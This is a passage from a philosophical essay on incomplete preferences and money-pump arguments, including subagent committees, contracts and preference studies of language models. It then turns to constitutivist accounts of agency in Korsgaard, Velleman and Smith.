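A *resolute* chooser picks a plan at the start and carries it out, even if it later prefers something else. It avoids dominated plans almost by definition, and Petersen doesn't give a separate proof. But it may have to choose against its preferences at the time, which Dynamic Strong Maximality never requires.

These results assume the system's preferences don't change. The proofs under uncertainty also use a single set of probabilities, so they don't directly cover a foundation whose trustees disagree about the chance of an epidemic. No rule can protect a system from offers it doesn't expect. In the sweetening tree, a foundation that doesn't know B leads to A⁺ may reasonably keep A and regret it. A chooser with complete preferences who was indifferent between A and B could make the same mistake.

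### Representation theorems and exploitation

Many writers on AI safety have said that "coherence theorems" rule out competent systems with incomplete preferences. According to these supposed theorems, an agent that doesn't behave like an expected-utility maximizer is liable to follow a dominated plan. These writers argue that highly advanced artificial agents would avoid dominated plans, and so will behave like expected-utility maximizers.

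Thornley replies that there are no such theorems. The results people usually cite are *representation theorems*, which show that preferences meeting certain axioms fit a certain mathematical form. Examples include von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Leonard Savage's, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Neither theorem is about dominated plans, so neither implies that a system will lose money if it violates the axioms and therefore lacks a utility function.

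Other results do concern losses but don't establish completeness. *Dutch book* arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. These arguments restrict an agent's beliefs rather than its preferences. The *complete class theorem* comes closer, because it shows that, under certain conditions, the undominated policies are the ones that maximize expected utility. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't be used to argue for completeness.

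Thornley's point is partly about what should be called a "theorem". Someone could defend each axiom with a money pump, then apply a representation theorem to the axioms together. That would be a good strategy if the money pumps worked, but each relies on assumptions about how a rational agent handles a series of choices, and the disagreement is about those assumptions.

### Gustafsson's case for completeness

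Johan Gustafsson carries out this strategy in the most detail in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He argues for completeness first, because his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity rely on it.

Gustafsson agrees that the souring tree is not enough by itself, because the foundation need not make the second trade. If it stops at B, the would-be exploiter has only swapped B for A. But Gustafsson thinks it matters that the foundation *might* end up with A⁻ without making any choice that looks irrational. If its preferences are rational and the whole sequence is not, at least one of the choices must be at fault.

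Gustafsson argues that the irrational choice can't be the trade of B for A⁻, because by then A is no longer available and the foundation doesn't prefer B to A⁻. This step relies on *Decision-Tree Separability*, the principle that whether an option is rational depends only on the parts of the tree that the chooser can still reach. Gustafsson concludes that the irrational choice must be giving up A. He adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the chooser actually goes on to do, so giving up A was irrational even if the foundation then keeps B.

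The result is a rule of precaution. A chooser shouldn't give up an option for a later choice between a worse version of it and something the chooser doesn't prefer to that worse version. This keeps the foundation out of trouble in the souring tree, but Gustafsson has a second scheme that turns the precaution against it. The foundation starts with the plan that saves 1,000 children and gets up to four offers to replace it:

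1. save 990 children
2. save 980 children
3. save 10,000 hectares of forest
4. save 9,900 hectares of forest

Accepting an offer ends the series, and refusing all four leaves the foundation with its original plan. Suppose there is a preferential gap between each malaria plan and each forest plan.

We can work backwards from the last offer, where the foundation might choose either 1,000 children or 9,900 hectares. Refusing the third offer might therefore leave it with 9,900 hectares and can't lead to anything it prefers to 10,000 hectares, so Precaution requires it to accept. The second offer is then in effect a choice between 980 children and 10,000 hectares, and the foundation might choose either. Refusing the first offer might therefore leave it with 980 children and can't lead to anything it prefers to 990 children, so it accepts 990. It could have saved 1,000 children by refusing every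 offer.

Unlike the souring tree, this scheme is supposed to *force* the foundation into a loss. Gustafsson also shows that it doesn't require assuming the foundation will choose rationally after it has made an irrational choice.

But it works only on a system that takes the precaution. A foundation with the veto rule refuses all four offers. With the Caprice Rule, it won't accept 980 children after refusing 990, or 9,900 hectares after refusing 10,000, so it can safely refuse the first two offers and end up with either 1,000 children or 10,000 hectares. Dynamic Strong Maximality leads to the same two outcomes.

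Thornley rejects the assumption that a system with gaps in its preferences won't follow a policy like the Caprice Rule. In Gustafsson's terms, this means rejecting Decision-Tree Separability, because under the Caprice Rule, whether an option is acceptable depends on what the system could have had earlier.

### Whether lost options should matter

Gustafsson considers a similar policy, which he calls the Conservative Approach: once you adopt a plan, follow it unless you prefer not to. He concedes that the argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this, but he doesn't think it does. Suppose the foundation planned to keep its original malaria plan and has reached the fourth offer. Its reason for not planning to take 9,900 hectares was that 10,000 were available. The 10,000 are no longer available, so in his view it wouldn't be irrational to take 9,900 now.

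In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley discusses several versions of this objection. Adam Elga finds it odd that two people with the same options and preferences could face different rational requirements just because one of them made a choice yesterday. Brian Hedden holds that what is rational for an agent to do depends only on their present state of mind, so past plans matter only if they have affected it.

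The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that an agent could look at the whole decision tree. This isn't quite fair to Gustafsson, because his agents know the whole tree in advance and reason backwards from the end. They can remember what they gave up, but he thinks it should no longer influence them, much as money spent on a bad film is no reason to sit through the rest.

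Seamus Bradley's main example seems to count against that position. In it, you can't rank a safari against a scuba-diving holiday, even when one comes with an extra $50. On Monday, you put $50 in the box with the safari tickets or the box with the scuba tickets. On Tuesday, you choose a box. If you put the money with the safari tickets and then take the scuba holiday, you end up $50 worse off than if you had put it with the scuba tickets. Blaming Monday's choice doesn't help, since the same complaint would apply to either box. Bradley concludes that taking the box without the money is irrational, even though you don't prefer the other one. That conclusion seems right, and it conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability.

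Even if Gustafsson is right about what rationality requires, a system might still follow the Caprice Rule reliably because somebody designed it that way. Gustafsson insists that giving up A in the souring tree is irrational even for a chooser who is certain that it will then keep B, but such a chooser can't be exploited. As Thornley points out, claiming that rationality requires completeness is different from claiming that capable artificial agents will have complete preferences. The argument about committees requires only that a capable system could keep its incomplete preferences and avoid exploitation, and on this point Thornley and Petersen have the stronger case.

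Some arguments for completeness don't rely on exploitation. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024) combines a version of Negative Dominance with the principle that one gamble is better overall than another if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. Together with some modest assumptions, these principles rule out many kinds of incompleteness in what is morally better, or better for a person. This may be a good reason to think that the values themselves are complete, but it doesn't give anyone a way to take a committee's money. After the coin toss in Lederman's fruit example, the member who gained would veto any offer to undo the result.

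### What every unexploitable system needs

Cyclic preferences are much harder to defend than incomplete ones. Suppose the collector prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, starts with A, and knows in advance that the dealer will make up to three offers. The dealer first offers to leave if the collector pays a cent. If the collector refuses, the dealer offers B in exchange for A. If the collector refuses again, the dealer offers C in exchange for A. Accepting any offer ends the series.

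The collector would take C at the last offer. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and he would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and paying a cent to keep A, so he pays to keep something he already had.

Gustafsson uses this scheme to show that foresight doesn't protect someone with cyclic preferences. The Caprice Rule and the Conservative Approach don't protect him either, because the collector can escape only by refusing something he prefers at the moment of choice. A resolute collector could do that, but any system that acts on its current preferences needs to avoid cycles of strict preference. If a cycle also includes ties, the dealer can break them with small bonuses and recover the cost at a step where the collector has a strict preference.

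The remaining condition is roughly Suzumura consistency. Richard Bradley explains that preferences meet this condition exactly when some complete and transitive ranking agrees with all of them. Many such rankings exist for the foundation, because we could give each child and each hectare any positive weight, rank options by their weighted totals, and never contradict a preference the foundation already has. The foundation can therefore avoid exploitation without choosing the weights.

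## Whether a committee turns into a single utility maximizer

A committee may have a reason to choose weights for its members even if it can avoid exploitation without doing so. In the sweetening tree, the foundation lost the chance to save ten more children because of its vetoes, and an agreement between the trustees would have prevented this. If effective committees keep making such agreements until they can rank all their options, their incomplete preferences are temporary. The second premise of the argument about committees would then be much weaker, because a committee capable enough to be dangerous would probably have become an ordinary utility maximizer already.

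Wentworth came to think that a committee does turn into a single utility maximizer. In *Why Subagents?*, he had let committee members trade goods but not sign contracts. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, persuaded him that contracts would complete the committee's preferences, and Wentworth and David Lorell published the argument in 2023 as *Why Not Subagents?*.

### Trading away vetoes

Wentworth and Lorell call a system's preferences *strongly incomplete* if it prefers option B to option A but has no preference between a third option, C, and either of them. The foundation's preferences are strongly incomplete because it prefers one of the malaria plans to another but has no preference between the forest plan and either of them.

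If there is no such trio, the options fall into tiers. Suppose the system has no preference between X and Y, and prefers Z to X. It must have some preference between Z and Y, or the three would form such a trio. It can't prefer Y to Z, because it would then also prefer Y to X. So Z ranks above both. We can number the tiers from the bottom up and use the numbers as utilities. There may still be gaps within a tier, but Wentworth and Lorell treat them as ties, where the system doesn't bother to trade one option for the other.

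In their example, John and David share a pizza and either can veto a swap.

| Pizza | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni pizza to mushroom. But John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy. They could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto over one of these swaps. Together they would then rank all five pizzas, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

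Whether this suits them both depends on how often each offer comes up. Suppose they will get exactly one offer. With probability 0.2 they will be holding mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and with probability 0.8 they will be holding anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. They have to decide on a contract before they know which offer they will get.

| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
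|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Both always waive | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| John always waives, David waives with probability 0.25 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

David would refuse the second contract because he would lose too much anchovy. The third contract solves this by randomizing, so that the overall chance of anchovy stays at 0.8 and the remaining 0.2 moves from mushroom to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so both gain, however strongly they feel about anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a balance always exists when both offers are possible. The chance of anchovy rises smoothly as John waives more often and falls smoothly as David waives more often, so some pair of probabilities leaves it unchanged.

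Other contracts would also work. If John always waives, both gain as long as David waives with a probability between 0.125 and 0.5. John prefers a higher probability and David prefers a lower one, so they have to bargain.

Under the third contract, the pair acts like a single agent whose utility is John's plus twice David's. This agent values mushroom at 4 and anchovy and pepperoni at 7 each, so it would always trade mushroom for anchovy and could let a die decide whether to trade anchovy for pepperoni. More generally, if the members agree on the probabilities and can randomize, any policy that cannot be improved for one member without hurting another maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities.

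Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because while they remain, a further contract would be an improvement by the committee's original preferences. The contracting stops only when the committee has a utility function. The function depends on how the subagents bargain, and Wentworth and Lorell allow that the bargaining may break down.

### What the contract requires

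First, the contract has to be enforced. John and David roll the die when they sign. With probability 0.25 David loses his veto, and his expected utility falls to 2.2. Otherwise he keeps it, and they are certain to get anchovy, which is worth only 1 to John. Either way, one of them is now worse off than without a contract and would like to get out of it.

The foundation can face the same problem without a die. Suppose it is equally likely to start with the malaria plan or the forest plan, and a donor will then offer it the other plan with a bonus that both trustees like. Each trustee values their preferred plan at 10, the other plan at 0 and the bonus at 1. Each decides in advance whether to veto a swap away from their preferred plan. Each cell gives the expected utility of the trustee who cares about children, then that of the trustee who cares about forests.

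| | Forest trustee vetoes | Forest trustee waives |
|---|---|---|
| **Children trustee vetoes** | 5, 5 | 10.5, 0.5 |
| **Children trustee waives** | 0.5, 10.5 | 6, 6 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each trustee does better by keeping the veto, whatever the other does, but if both keep it they get 5 each instead of 6. They might still cooperate if they expect to face such choices indefinitely, or if they can bind themselves. Subagents that are near copies of each other can also cooperate, because each can expect the other to reason as it does. So can programs that read each other's code and decide whether to cooperate based on what they find. This suggests that a committee of similar programs would merge more easily than a company or a market.

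The members also need roughly the same beliefs. If John thinks they are as likely to be holding mushroom as anchovy, he will agree to always waive his veto only if David waives his at least half the time. If David thinks the chance of holding mushroom is 10%, he will agree to waive his at most about 22% of the time. No contract of this form satisfies both, although Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people with different beliefs could add bets or insurance to the contract.

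Readers of the essay also objected that contracts cost something to draw up and that members may hide how much they care. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each privately know what a good is worth to them, no bargaining procedure can in general guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Wentworth and Lorell point out that a third party could earn a fee by arranging the missing contracts, and ask why economists who deny that markets have a representative agent aren't already rich. But neighbours who block each other's building projects can stay deadlocked for decades, which suggests that such contracts are often hard to arrange.

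Some changes are also irreversible. Suppose John and David are in danger. If David is dead either way, the pair prefer John being free to John being in prison. They have no preference between either of these outcomes and one in which David lives and John dies. The contract would have them move from the outcome where John is in prison and David is dead to the one where David is alive and John is dead, and then to the one where John is free and David is dead. This would require bringing David, and then John, back to life. Wentworth accepts that his argument is weaker when one of the necessary swaps has no chance of happening. The committee would then have no reason to prefer completing its preferences to leaving them as they are.

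A gap in preferences may also protect something the system values. Before having children, people may have no preference between the children they might have. Most would refuse a pill that made them permanently indifferent between those children. The pill would stop them from passing up sure gains, but once they had a child, they would be willing to trade that child for another plus half a cent.

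### Whether foresight makes the contract unnecessary

Thornley replied to Wentworth and Lorell that their argument applies only to systems that use the veto rule one offer at a time. A system that follows the Caprice Rule doesn't need a contract if it knows that both swaps will be available, because it won't keep mushroom when it could get pepperoni.

A system that doesn't know about the second swap may miss out on the pepperoni, but it doesn't know that it lost anything because of its preferences, so the loss gives it no reason to change them. Thornley compares this to not buying a lottery ticket that would have won.

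Wentworth and Lorell had noticed something similar, that their subagents ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign contracts. This makes sense if something outside the system, such as a designer, evolution or a training process, sets its preferences in advance. Thornley accepts that a farsighted designer could improve a shortsighted system by completing its preferences. But the usual claim was that capable agents would see for themselves the need to complete their preferences, and a designer can also leave them incomplete.

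Even for a designer, Thornley argues, completion doesn't always help. Suppose a shortsighted system will face one of two decision trees, each with probability 0.5. Both begin with a choice between A and B. In one tree, choosing B would allow the system to swap it for A⁺, a better version of A. In the other, choosing A would allow it to swap for B⁺. The system follows a dominated plan if it chooses A in the first tree or B in the second. If it chooses A with probability p, the chance of this is

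0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

Making the system always choose A, or always choose B, changes p but leaves the total chance at 0.5. If the trees instead have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, always choosing B reduces the chance to 0.4. To reduce it further, the designer would have to give the system foresight, and with foresight it could use the Caprice Rule.

This case is less damaging to the contract argument than it looks. Suppose the system chooses between A and B by tossing a coin and never swaps afterwards, so it gets each half the time. If it instead accepted every swap to A⁺ or B⁺, it would get A, A⁺, B and B⁺ a quarter of the time each. Half of the A outcomes would become A⁺ and half of the B outcomes would become B⁺, which is a clear improvement even though the chance of a dominated plan is still 0.5. Thornley himself says that minimizing this chance isn't always best. A system that accepts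 these swaps also acts as if it ranked A and B equally and ranked A⁺ and B⁺ above them both.

Wentworth replied that real systems rarely know which trades they will be offered. He suspects that small decision trees make the Caprice Rule look better than it is, because they assign zero probability to most possible trades. Thornley answered that the rule also works with probabilities. If a system that takes B has a 50% chance of being offered A⁺ for it, and would accept with probability p, then taking B is a gamble that yields A⁺ with probability 0.5p and B otherwise. The system can compare that gamble with A, and if it has no preference between them, neither choice is dominated.

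That answer works once the system is holding a particular pizza, because each swap then hurts either John or David, so refusing it is not a mistake. But John and David make their contract before they know which pizza they have, and at that point a policy of vetoing every swap is worse for both of them than the contract. A system that applied the Caprice Rule to whole policies at this stage would reject the veto policy without needing a contract. Its behaviour would then be consistent with maximizing a weighted sum of the two utilities, just as it would have been under the contract.

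### Whether choices gradually complete preferences

One commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* argued that the Caprice Rule still completes a system's preferences, but more slowly. Each choice between unranked options limits what the system may choose later, much as a new preference would. In the souring tree, for instance, a foundation that has traded for the forest plan has to keep it.

Thornley replied that preferences would become complete only after a wide enough range of choices, which might take a very long time or never happen. He acknowledged that he had not solved a related problem. A system that follows the rule is indifferent to having the gaps in its preferences filled, because filling one never makes it do anything it currently dislikes. Its preferences therefore give it no reason to resist such a change.

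Petersen calls the gradual process *trammelling*. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* contains several results on how far it can go under Dynamic Strong Maximality, the similar rule for whole plans. Petersen thinks no trammelling occurs if the system knows its decision tree or has probabilities for every branch. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but this doesn't reveal a preference for hay, because the mule was equally willing to walk towards the water.

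His formal results are about systems that face choices they had never imagined. If those choices lead only to outcomes the system already knew about, it remains as free as before to choose among the acceptable options. New outcomes can cause trammelling. This would happen if the foundation in the souring tree learned of the plan to save 990 children only after choosing the forest plan.

Petersen limits this effect by sorting options into *comparability classes*. The system can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. He proves that, without chance events, at least as many options remain open as there are classes, and that these are roughly the best options from each class. However many offers the foundation gets, it can still choose either its best malaria plan or its best forest plan.

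But this bound doesn't apply to many committees. The pepperoni lover and the mushroom lover can agree on how plain cheese compares with pepperoni and with mushroom, but not on how pepperoni compares with mushroom, so their pizzas can't be sorted into such classes. Another of Petersen's results requires only transitive preferences. It guarantees that the system can choose freely among options it can't compare with each other, as long as it prefers no other option to them. This applies to a foundation with a fixed budget that can save more children only by saving less forest.

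Wentworth objects that Petersen has defined the problem away, because a system that picks one acceptable plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences has completed its preferences at the start. Petersen answers that the set of acceptable plans shows which outcomes the system has no preference between, and that picking one plan doesn't change this.

Wentworth is right that a single history may not distinguish John and David from one agent with fixed weights. But if nothing fixes the weights in advance, the same two people might settle on different ones next time. The second premise is only that a composite optimizer *can* safely keep the gaps in its preferences, and the contract argument doesn't refute that. The argument does give a committee that can easily enforce contracts a reason to close its gaps, so the premise is more likely to hold for markets, governments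 and loosely connected software than for a system whose parts can easily bind each other.

### When merging benefits every member

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) ask when several agents can form a larger one that leaves every member better off. They represent each agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, assuming that an agent gives high probability to what it tries to bring about. An outcome's utility to an agent is the logarithm of the probability the agent assigns to it, which matches how developers train language models to predict text.

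They combine the members' distributions by *logarithmic pooling*. For members P₁ to Pₙ with positive weights β₁ to βₙ that add up to one, the combined distribution is

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A member benefits if its expected utility is higher under P than under its own distribution.

Suppose two members both give a polite answer a probability of 0.9. One gives a blunt answer 0.09 and a joke 0.01, and the other swaps those two probabilities. With equal weights, the pool gives the polite answer about 0.94 and each of the others about 0.03. Each member's expected utility rises from −0.358 to −0.318, because the pool moves probability from the answers they disagree about to the one they both favour. Averaging their probabilities would instead lower it to −0.445. Averaging is equivalent to choosing a member at random and using its probabilities,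 and each member's second choice is the other's last choice.

Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never benefit one member without harming another. The same is true of logarithmic pooling when there are only two possible outcomes and the members differ. With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can benefit every member, as in this example, but for some sets of members no choice of weights does. A group may also benefit from joining a larger one while one of its own members loses.

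These results don't rule out the contract between John and David. In this theory, each member compares the merger with getting its own way entirely, whereas John and David only have to do better than a deadlock. The theory also doesn't show that a neural network contains real subagents. Lee and colleagues prove that we can split any distribution that gives every outcome a nonzero probability into any number of different members, so such a split is little evidence about a network's internal structure.

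### Whether language models have complete preferences

Language models provide some evidence about whether capable systems end up with complete preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. More capable models chose more decisively, and the order of the options affected their answers less. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled trios of preferences formed a cycle.

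Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a proxy for completeness, but they instructed the models to answer only "A" or "B", so no model could report that it was unable to rank the two options. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the method with seven newer models. A single utility ranking predicted, on average, 94.4% of the choices not used to fit it. This is good evidence that forced choices follow a pattern, but the paper also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour.

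Such studies can also use "completeness" in a different sense. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested twelve models on choices between investments and measured completeness as the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on the menu. A model could score perfectly by obeying the instruction to pick one of the options, even if it had no preference between them. The models' choices were almost perfectly transitive, but adding a clearly inferior third investment could change how strongly a model favoured one of the first two.

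Models often don't choose between two values when they are allowed other answers. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare pairs of values, with the option to answer "equal preference" or "depends". These neutral answers made up 48.2% to 100% of responses, depending on the model. Not all of them were gaps in preference, since a respondent may answer "depends" because the question leaves out an important detail.

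Offering another option may also encourage models to choose it. In the true-or-false and multiple-choice tests in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models chose an extra option labelled "Unknown" just as often when the label was replaced with an irrelevant word such as "Triangular". Models can also fail to choose such an option when it is correct. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to compare bundles that the preferences described in the prompt left unranked. Two models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", although they correctly answered every matching question that had a definite answer. The test only covered reasoning about preferences given in a prompt, but it suggests that a model may fill in gaps in preferences without noticing them.

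In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for several rankings within one model. They questioned seven language models repeatedly about moral dilemmas, jokes, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If a model's choices came from one ranking plus the same kind of random noise for every option, they would satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*, which means that if the model picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it picks A over C at a rate no lower than the higher of those two rates. The models' choices violated this rule more than chance would explain, and a mixture of several rankings often predicted them better than a single one.

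Preferential gaps would produce the same kind of departure. Suppose a model almost always picks A⁺ over A, but picks A and B equally often because it has no preference between them. A single noisy ranking of this kind would make it pick A⁺ over B almost every time. A model with a gap might still pick B over A⁺ half the time. We would expect the same from a model that used two rankings equally often, one with B at the top and the other with B at the bottom. So a mixture of rankings can behave like a committee, even though only one ranking determines each choice and the others can't veto it.

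The mixtures may have a simpler explanation than conflicting values. Chawla and colleagues measured the effective number of rankings in each mixture, which is 1 if a single ranking accounts for all the choices. For OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, the figure was 2.43 for moral dilemmas but 4.86 for city populations. The estimates become less reliable at around five rankings, but conflicting values can hardly explain why a model gives inconsistent answers about which of two cities is larger.

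## What constitutivists say an agent must be

A committee can be effective even if its preferences stay incomplete. The third premise of the argument about committees is that such a system is not a rational agent in the constitutivists' sense. Whether that is true depends on what constitutivists require of an agent, and Korsgaard, Velleman and Smith start from different conditions on agency and derive different norms from them.

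### Korsgaard: the whole person acts

Korsgaard holds that an action is the work of a whole person. If only part of someone produces a movement, it happens in them and is not something they do. Suppose a man on a diet wants some cake and eats it. Whether he *acted* depends on how his desire led to the eating.

Korsgaard (2008), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, contrasts two pictures of what goes on inside a man who wants to eat some cake. In the *Combat Model*, which she attributes to Hume, reason and passion are separate forces that fight for control, and the self is their battlefield. In the *Constitutional Model*, which she finds in Plato and Kant, the self is like a city with a constitution: desires make proposals, and reason decides whether to adopt them. If the man's reason approves eating the cake, he eats it as a whole person, not because one force inside him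 beat another.

Michael Garnett, in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, illustrates the second model with a country. If Canada's foreign minister demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology, Canada has made that demand, because its constitution gives the minister authority to speak for the country on foreign affairs. A Canadian pundit who demands the same thing speaks only as an individual. The minister's authority doesn't depend on being stronger than the pundit. Likewise, on this model, reason has authority to represent a person because of its role, not because it overpowers the person's desires.

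In her book *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard treats acting as making yourself the cause of some end. She derives two principles from this:

- **The hypothetical imperative:** you must be a *cause*, so you have to take some effective means to your end.
- **The categorical imperative:** *you* must be the cause, and not some force at work in you, so you have to act only on maxims that you can will as universal laws.

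A maxim describes an act, its end and the circumstances. An agent wills the maxim as a universal law, in the thin sense Korsgaard uses here, when it regards the act as worth doing for that end in all relevantly similar circumstances.

To explain why being the cause of your end requires this, Korsgaard argues against *particularistic willing*, which means acting on a reason that applies only to the present case. When two desires conflict, someone who chooses between them, rather than watching to see which one wins, must identify with something besides the two desires. Korsgaard thinks this has to be a principle of choice, which applies to other cases too. A particularistic willer has no such principle, so there is only a heap of unrelated impulses and nobody to be the cause of anything.

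Garnett doubts that we need a principle for this. He borrows Harry Frankfurt's example of a mother who concludes that she should give up her child for adoption, but can't bring herself to sign the papers. She sides with her desire to keep this child and has no view about what other mothers should do or what she would do with another child. Keeping the child still seems to be her own action.

Korsgaard objects that a particularistic willer can identify the desire only as the one they are acting on now, which is uninformative. Garnett answers that the mother can know what type of desire she has and still want only this instance of it to move her, much as a small child wants his own blanket and no other.

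Even if Korsgaard is right about this, she still has to derive morality from it. On her account, the moral law requires us to act only on maxims that all rational beings could act on together in a workable cooperative system. The thin categorical imperative is much less demanding. Suppose two people want the same object, and each takes this as a reason to shoot the other. Each can admit that the other has an equally good reason, and conclude only that it would be wise to shoot first.

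Korsgaard therefore argues that reasons are *public*, meaning that one person's reasons have force for other people. She begins with a single life, using Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman, a socialist, who will one day inherit land and wants to give it to the peasants. He expects to become more conservative, so he signs a contract now that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later begs her to. Korsgaard says that he treats his older self's reasons as obstacles and is therefore at war with himself. To be one agent over time, he would have to treat those reasons as having force for him now, so they would not be private to his older self.

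This is the weakest step in her derivation. Garnett imagines a nobleman who thinks that every nobleman has a reason to give his land to his own serfs. He can condemn his older self as irrational for wanting to keep the land, so he applies one standard to his whole life. But the reason is still private, and nothing commits him to giving weight to anyone else's reasons. A machine whose only goal was paperclips, and which evaluated its past and future conduct by that goal, might be unified in the same way.

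### The problem of bad action

Korsgaard's account also seems to prove too much. If the moral law is part of what makes something an action, then an immoral action is impossible, and a murderer hasn't done anything we could blame him for.

Korsgaard replies, as she does about houses, that agency comes in degrees because unity does, so a bad action is a defective action. She takes her examples from Plato's *Republic*, where a principle of honour, prudence, wantonness or obsession can govern a soul instead of justice. People with such principles have a constitution, so they can act, but she thinks their principles unify them less well than justice would.

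Korsgaard's most detailed example is Jeremy, a student who sits down to revise for an exam. He feels restless, so he goes for a walk. He sees an interesting book in a shop window, but on his way to look at it he meets a friend who invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without the beer, in too much pain to study. Each impulse undoes the one before it, and she concludes that Jeremy is almost incapable of effective action.

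Garnett questions whether Jeremy is disunified, since he follows one principle all evening, which is to do whatever he most wants at the moment. A just person could spend the same evening for better reasons, if the book were a rare present for his father and he were in love with the friend. Korsgaard also ranks the tyrant as less unified than Jeremy, though the tyrant never wavers from a single obsession. Pauer-Studer similarly points out that people who do evil often plan with great care and seem to act as unified agents.

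According to Garnett, Korsgaard uses "unity" in two senses. The argument against particularistic willing is about having some principle of choice, which a person either has or lacks. The reply about degrees needs a richer sense of unity, which some principles provide better than others. Even if agency requires unity in the first sense, it may not require it in the second. States also need some kind of unity, but we don't generally consider a republic defective for separating the powers of government.

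Pauer-Studer thinks two of Korsgaard's claims conflict. Korsgaard justifies morality by treating an autonomous will as one that follows the categorical imperative, but she explains bad action by saying that an autonomous person can choose the wrong law. Pauer-Studer thinks we have to give up the first claim, and suggests that the categorical imperative is constitutive of the practice of morality rather than of agency as such. People can then break a moral rule while still accepting the practice, and someone who rejects the practice entirely stops being a *moral* agent.

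This makes bad action easy to understand, but it undermines the first premise of the argument about committees, at least for moral norms. If moral norms come from a practice rather than from agency itself, something could be an agent without having joined the practice.

### Velleman: action makes sense to the one who acts

Velleman asks much less of an agent. Velleman (2014), in *Responses to Critics*, starts with a person who is crying uncontrollably and then settles down to have a good cry. At first, the crying just happens. Then the person realizes what they are crying about and keeps crying, partly because it now seems like the thing to do. Grief is still the main motive, but a drive towards self-understanding now supports it. If the person had found nothing to cry about, the same drive would have worked against the grief, and the tears would have tapered off.

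For Velleman, behaviour is an action when it is guided by the aim of doing what makes sense to oneself. He infers that every action should be intelligible to the person who performs it, just as truth is a standard for every belief because belief aims at truth. An agent doesn't try to do as many intelligible things as possible, any more than a sensible believer tries to collect as many truths as possible. Agents have other motives, and act on them only if doing so makes sense to them.

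Hazlett (2009), in a review of Velleman's book *How We Get Along*, accepts that crying may be a kind of performance, but objects that some other actions don't seem to be. When he is hungry and bites into a bagel, he says, he just wants the bagel and isn't trying to do something intelligible. He concedes that this may miss Velleman's main point, that intelligibility is the standard for actions whether or not anyone cares about it. Velleman also thinks the drive to be intelligible is largely unconscious, and describes practical reasoning as the tip of an iceberg.

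Philip Clark questions how general the aim is. As Velleman reports the objection, Clark accepts for the sake of argument that someone cooking shrimp Alfredo aims to make sense of cooking shrimp Alfredo, but denies that the cook must therefore have a further aim of making sense in everything they do. If each action had its own separate aim, no single standard would apply to all agents. Velleman replies that before deciding what to cook, the cook already aims to do whichever thing makes more sense, and that this aim can't yet be about cooking shrimp Alfredo.

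In *How We Get Along*, Velleman (2009) argues that intelligibility leads toward morality through our dealings with other people. He compares us to improvising actors who play themselves. We understand ourselves more easily when the people around us understand us too, so we develop shared ways of behaving that everyone can recognize. Velleman argues that this pushes a community toward ways of life that are open and mutual and that apply to everyone. He calls practical reasoning "pro-moral", but says that it provides rational grounds for morality without guaranteeing it. His account can therefore explain bad action, since a cruel act can make perfect sense to the person who does it.

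What makes sense for people to do depends on who they already are, and this is a problem for Velleman's view. Hazlett points out that if people can't make honest sense of themselves without traditional gender roles, the view implies that they should keep those roles. It also seems to imply that a committed racist shouldn't share a drinking fountain with people of another race if he can't make sense of doing so. Velleman could answer that more open ways of life are easier to understand in the long run. But that gives a reason to change only to those who need other people's help to understand themselves, and a machine with one simple goal and good insight into its own workings might not need it.

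### Smith: what an ideal agent would want

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Michael Smith says that his own *The Moral Problem* (1994) was wrong about how we can criticize what people want for its own sake, and that a better answer comes from thinking about what agents are. *The Ethics of Agency* (Smith 2025) develops that answer.

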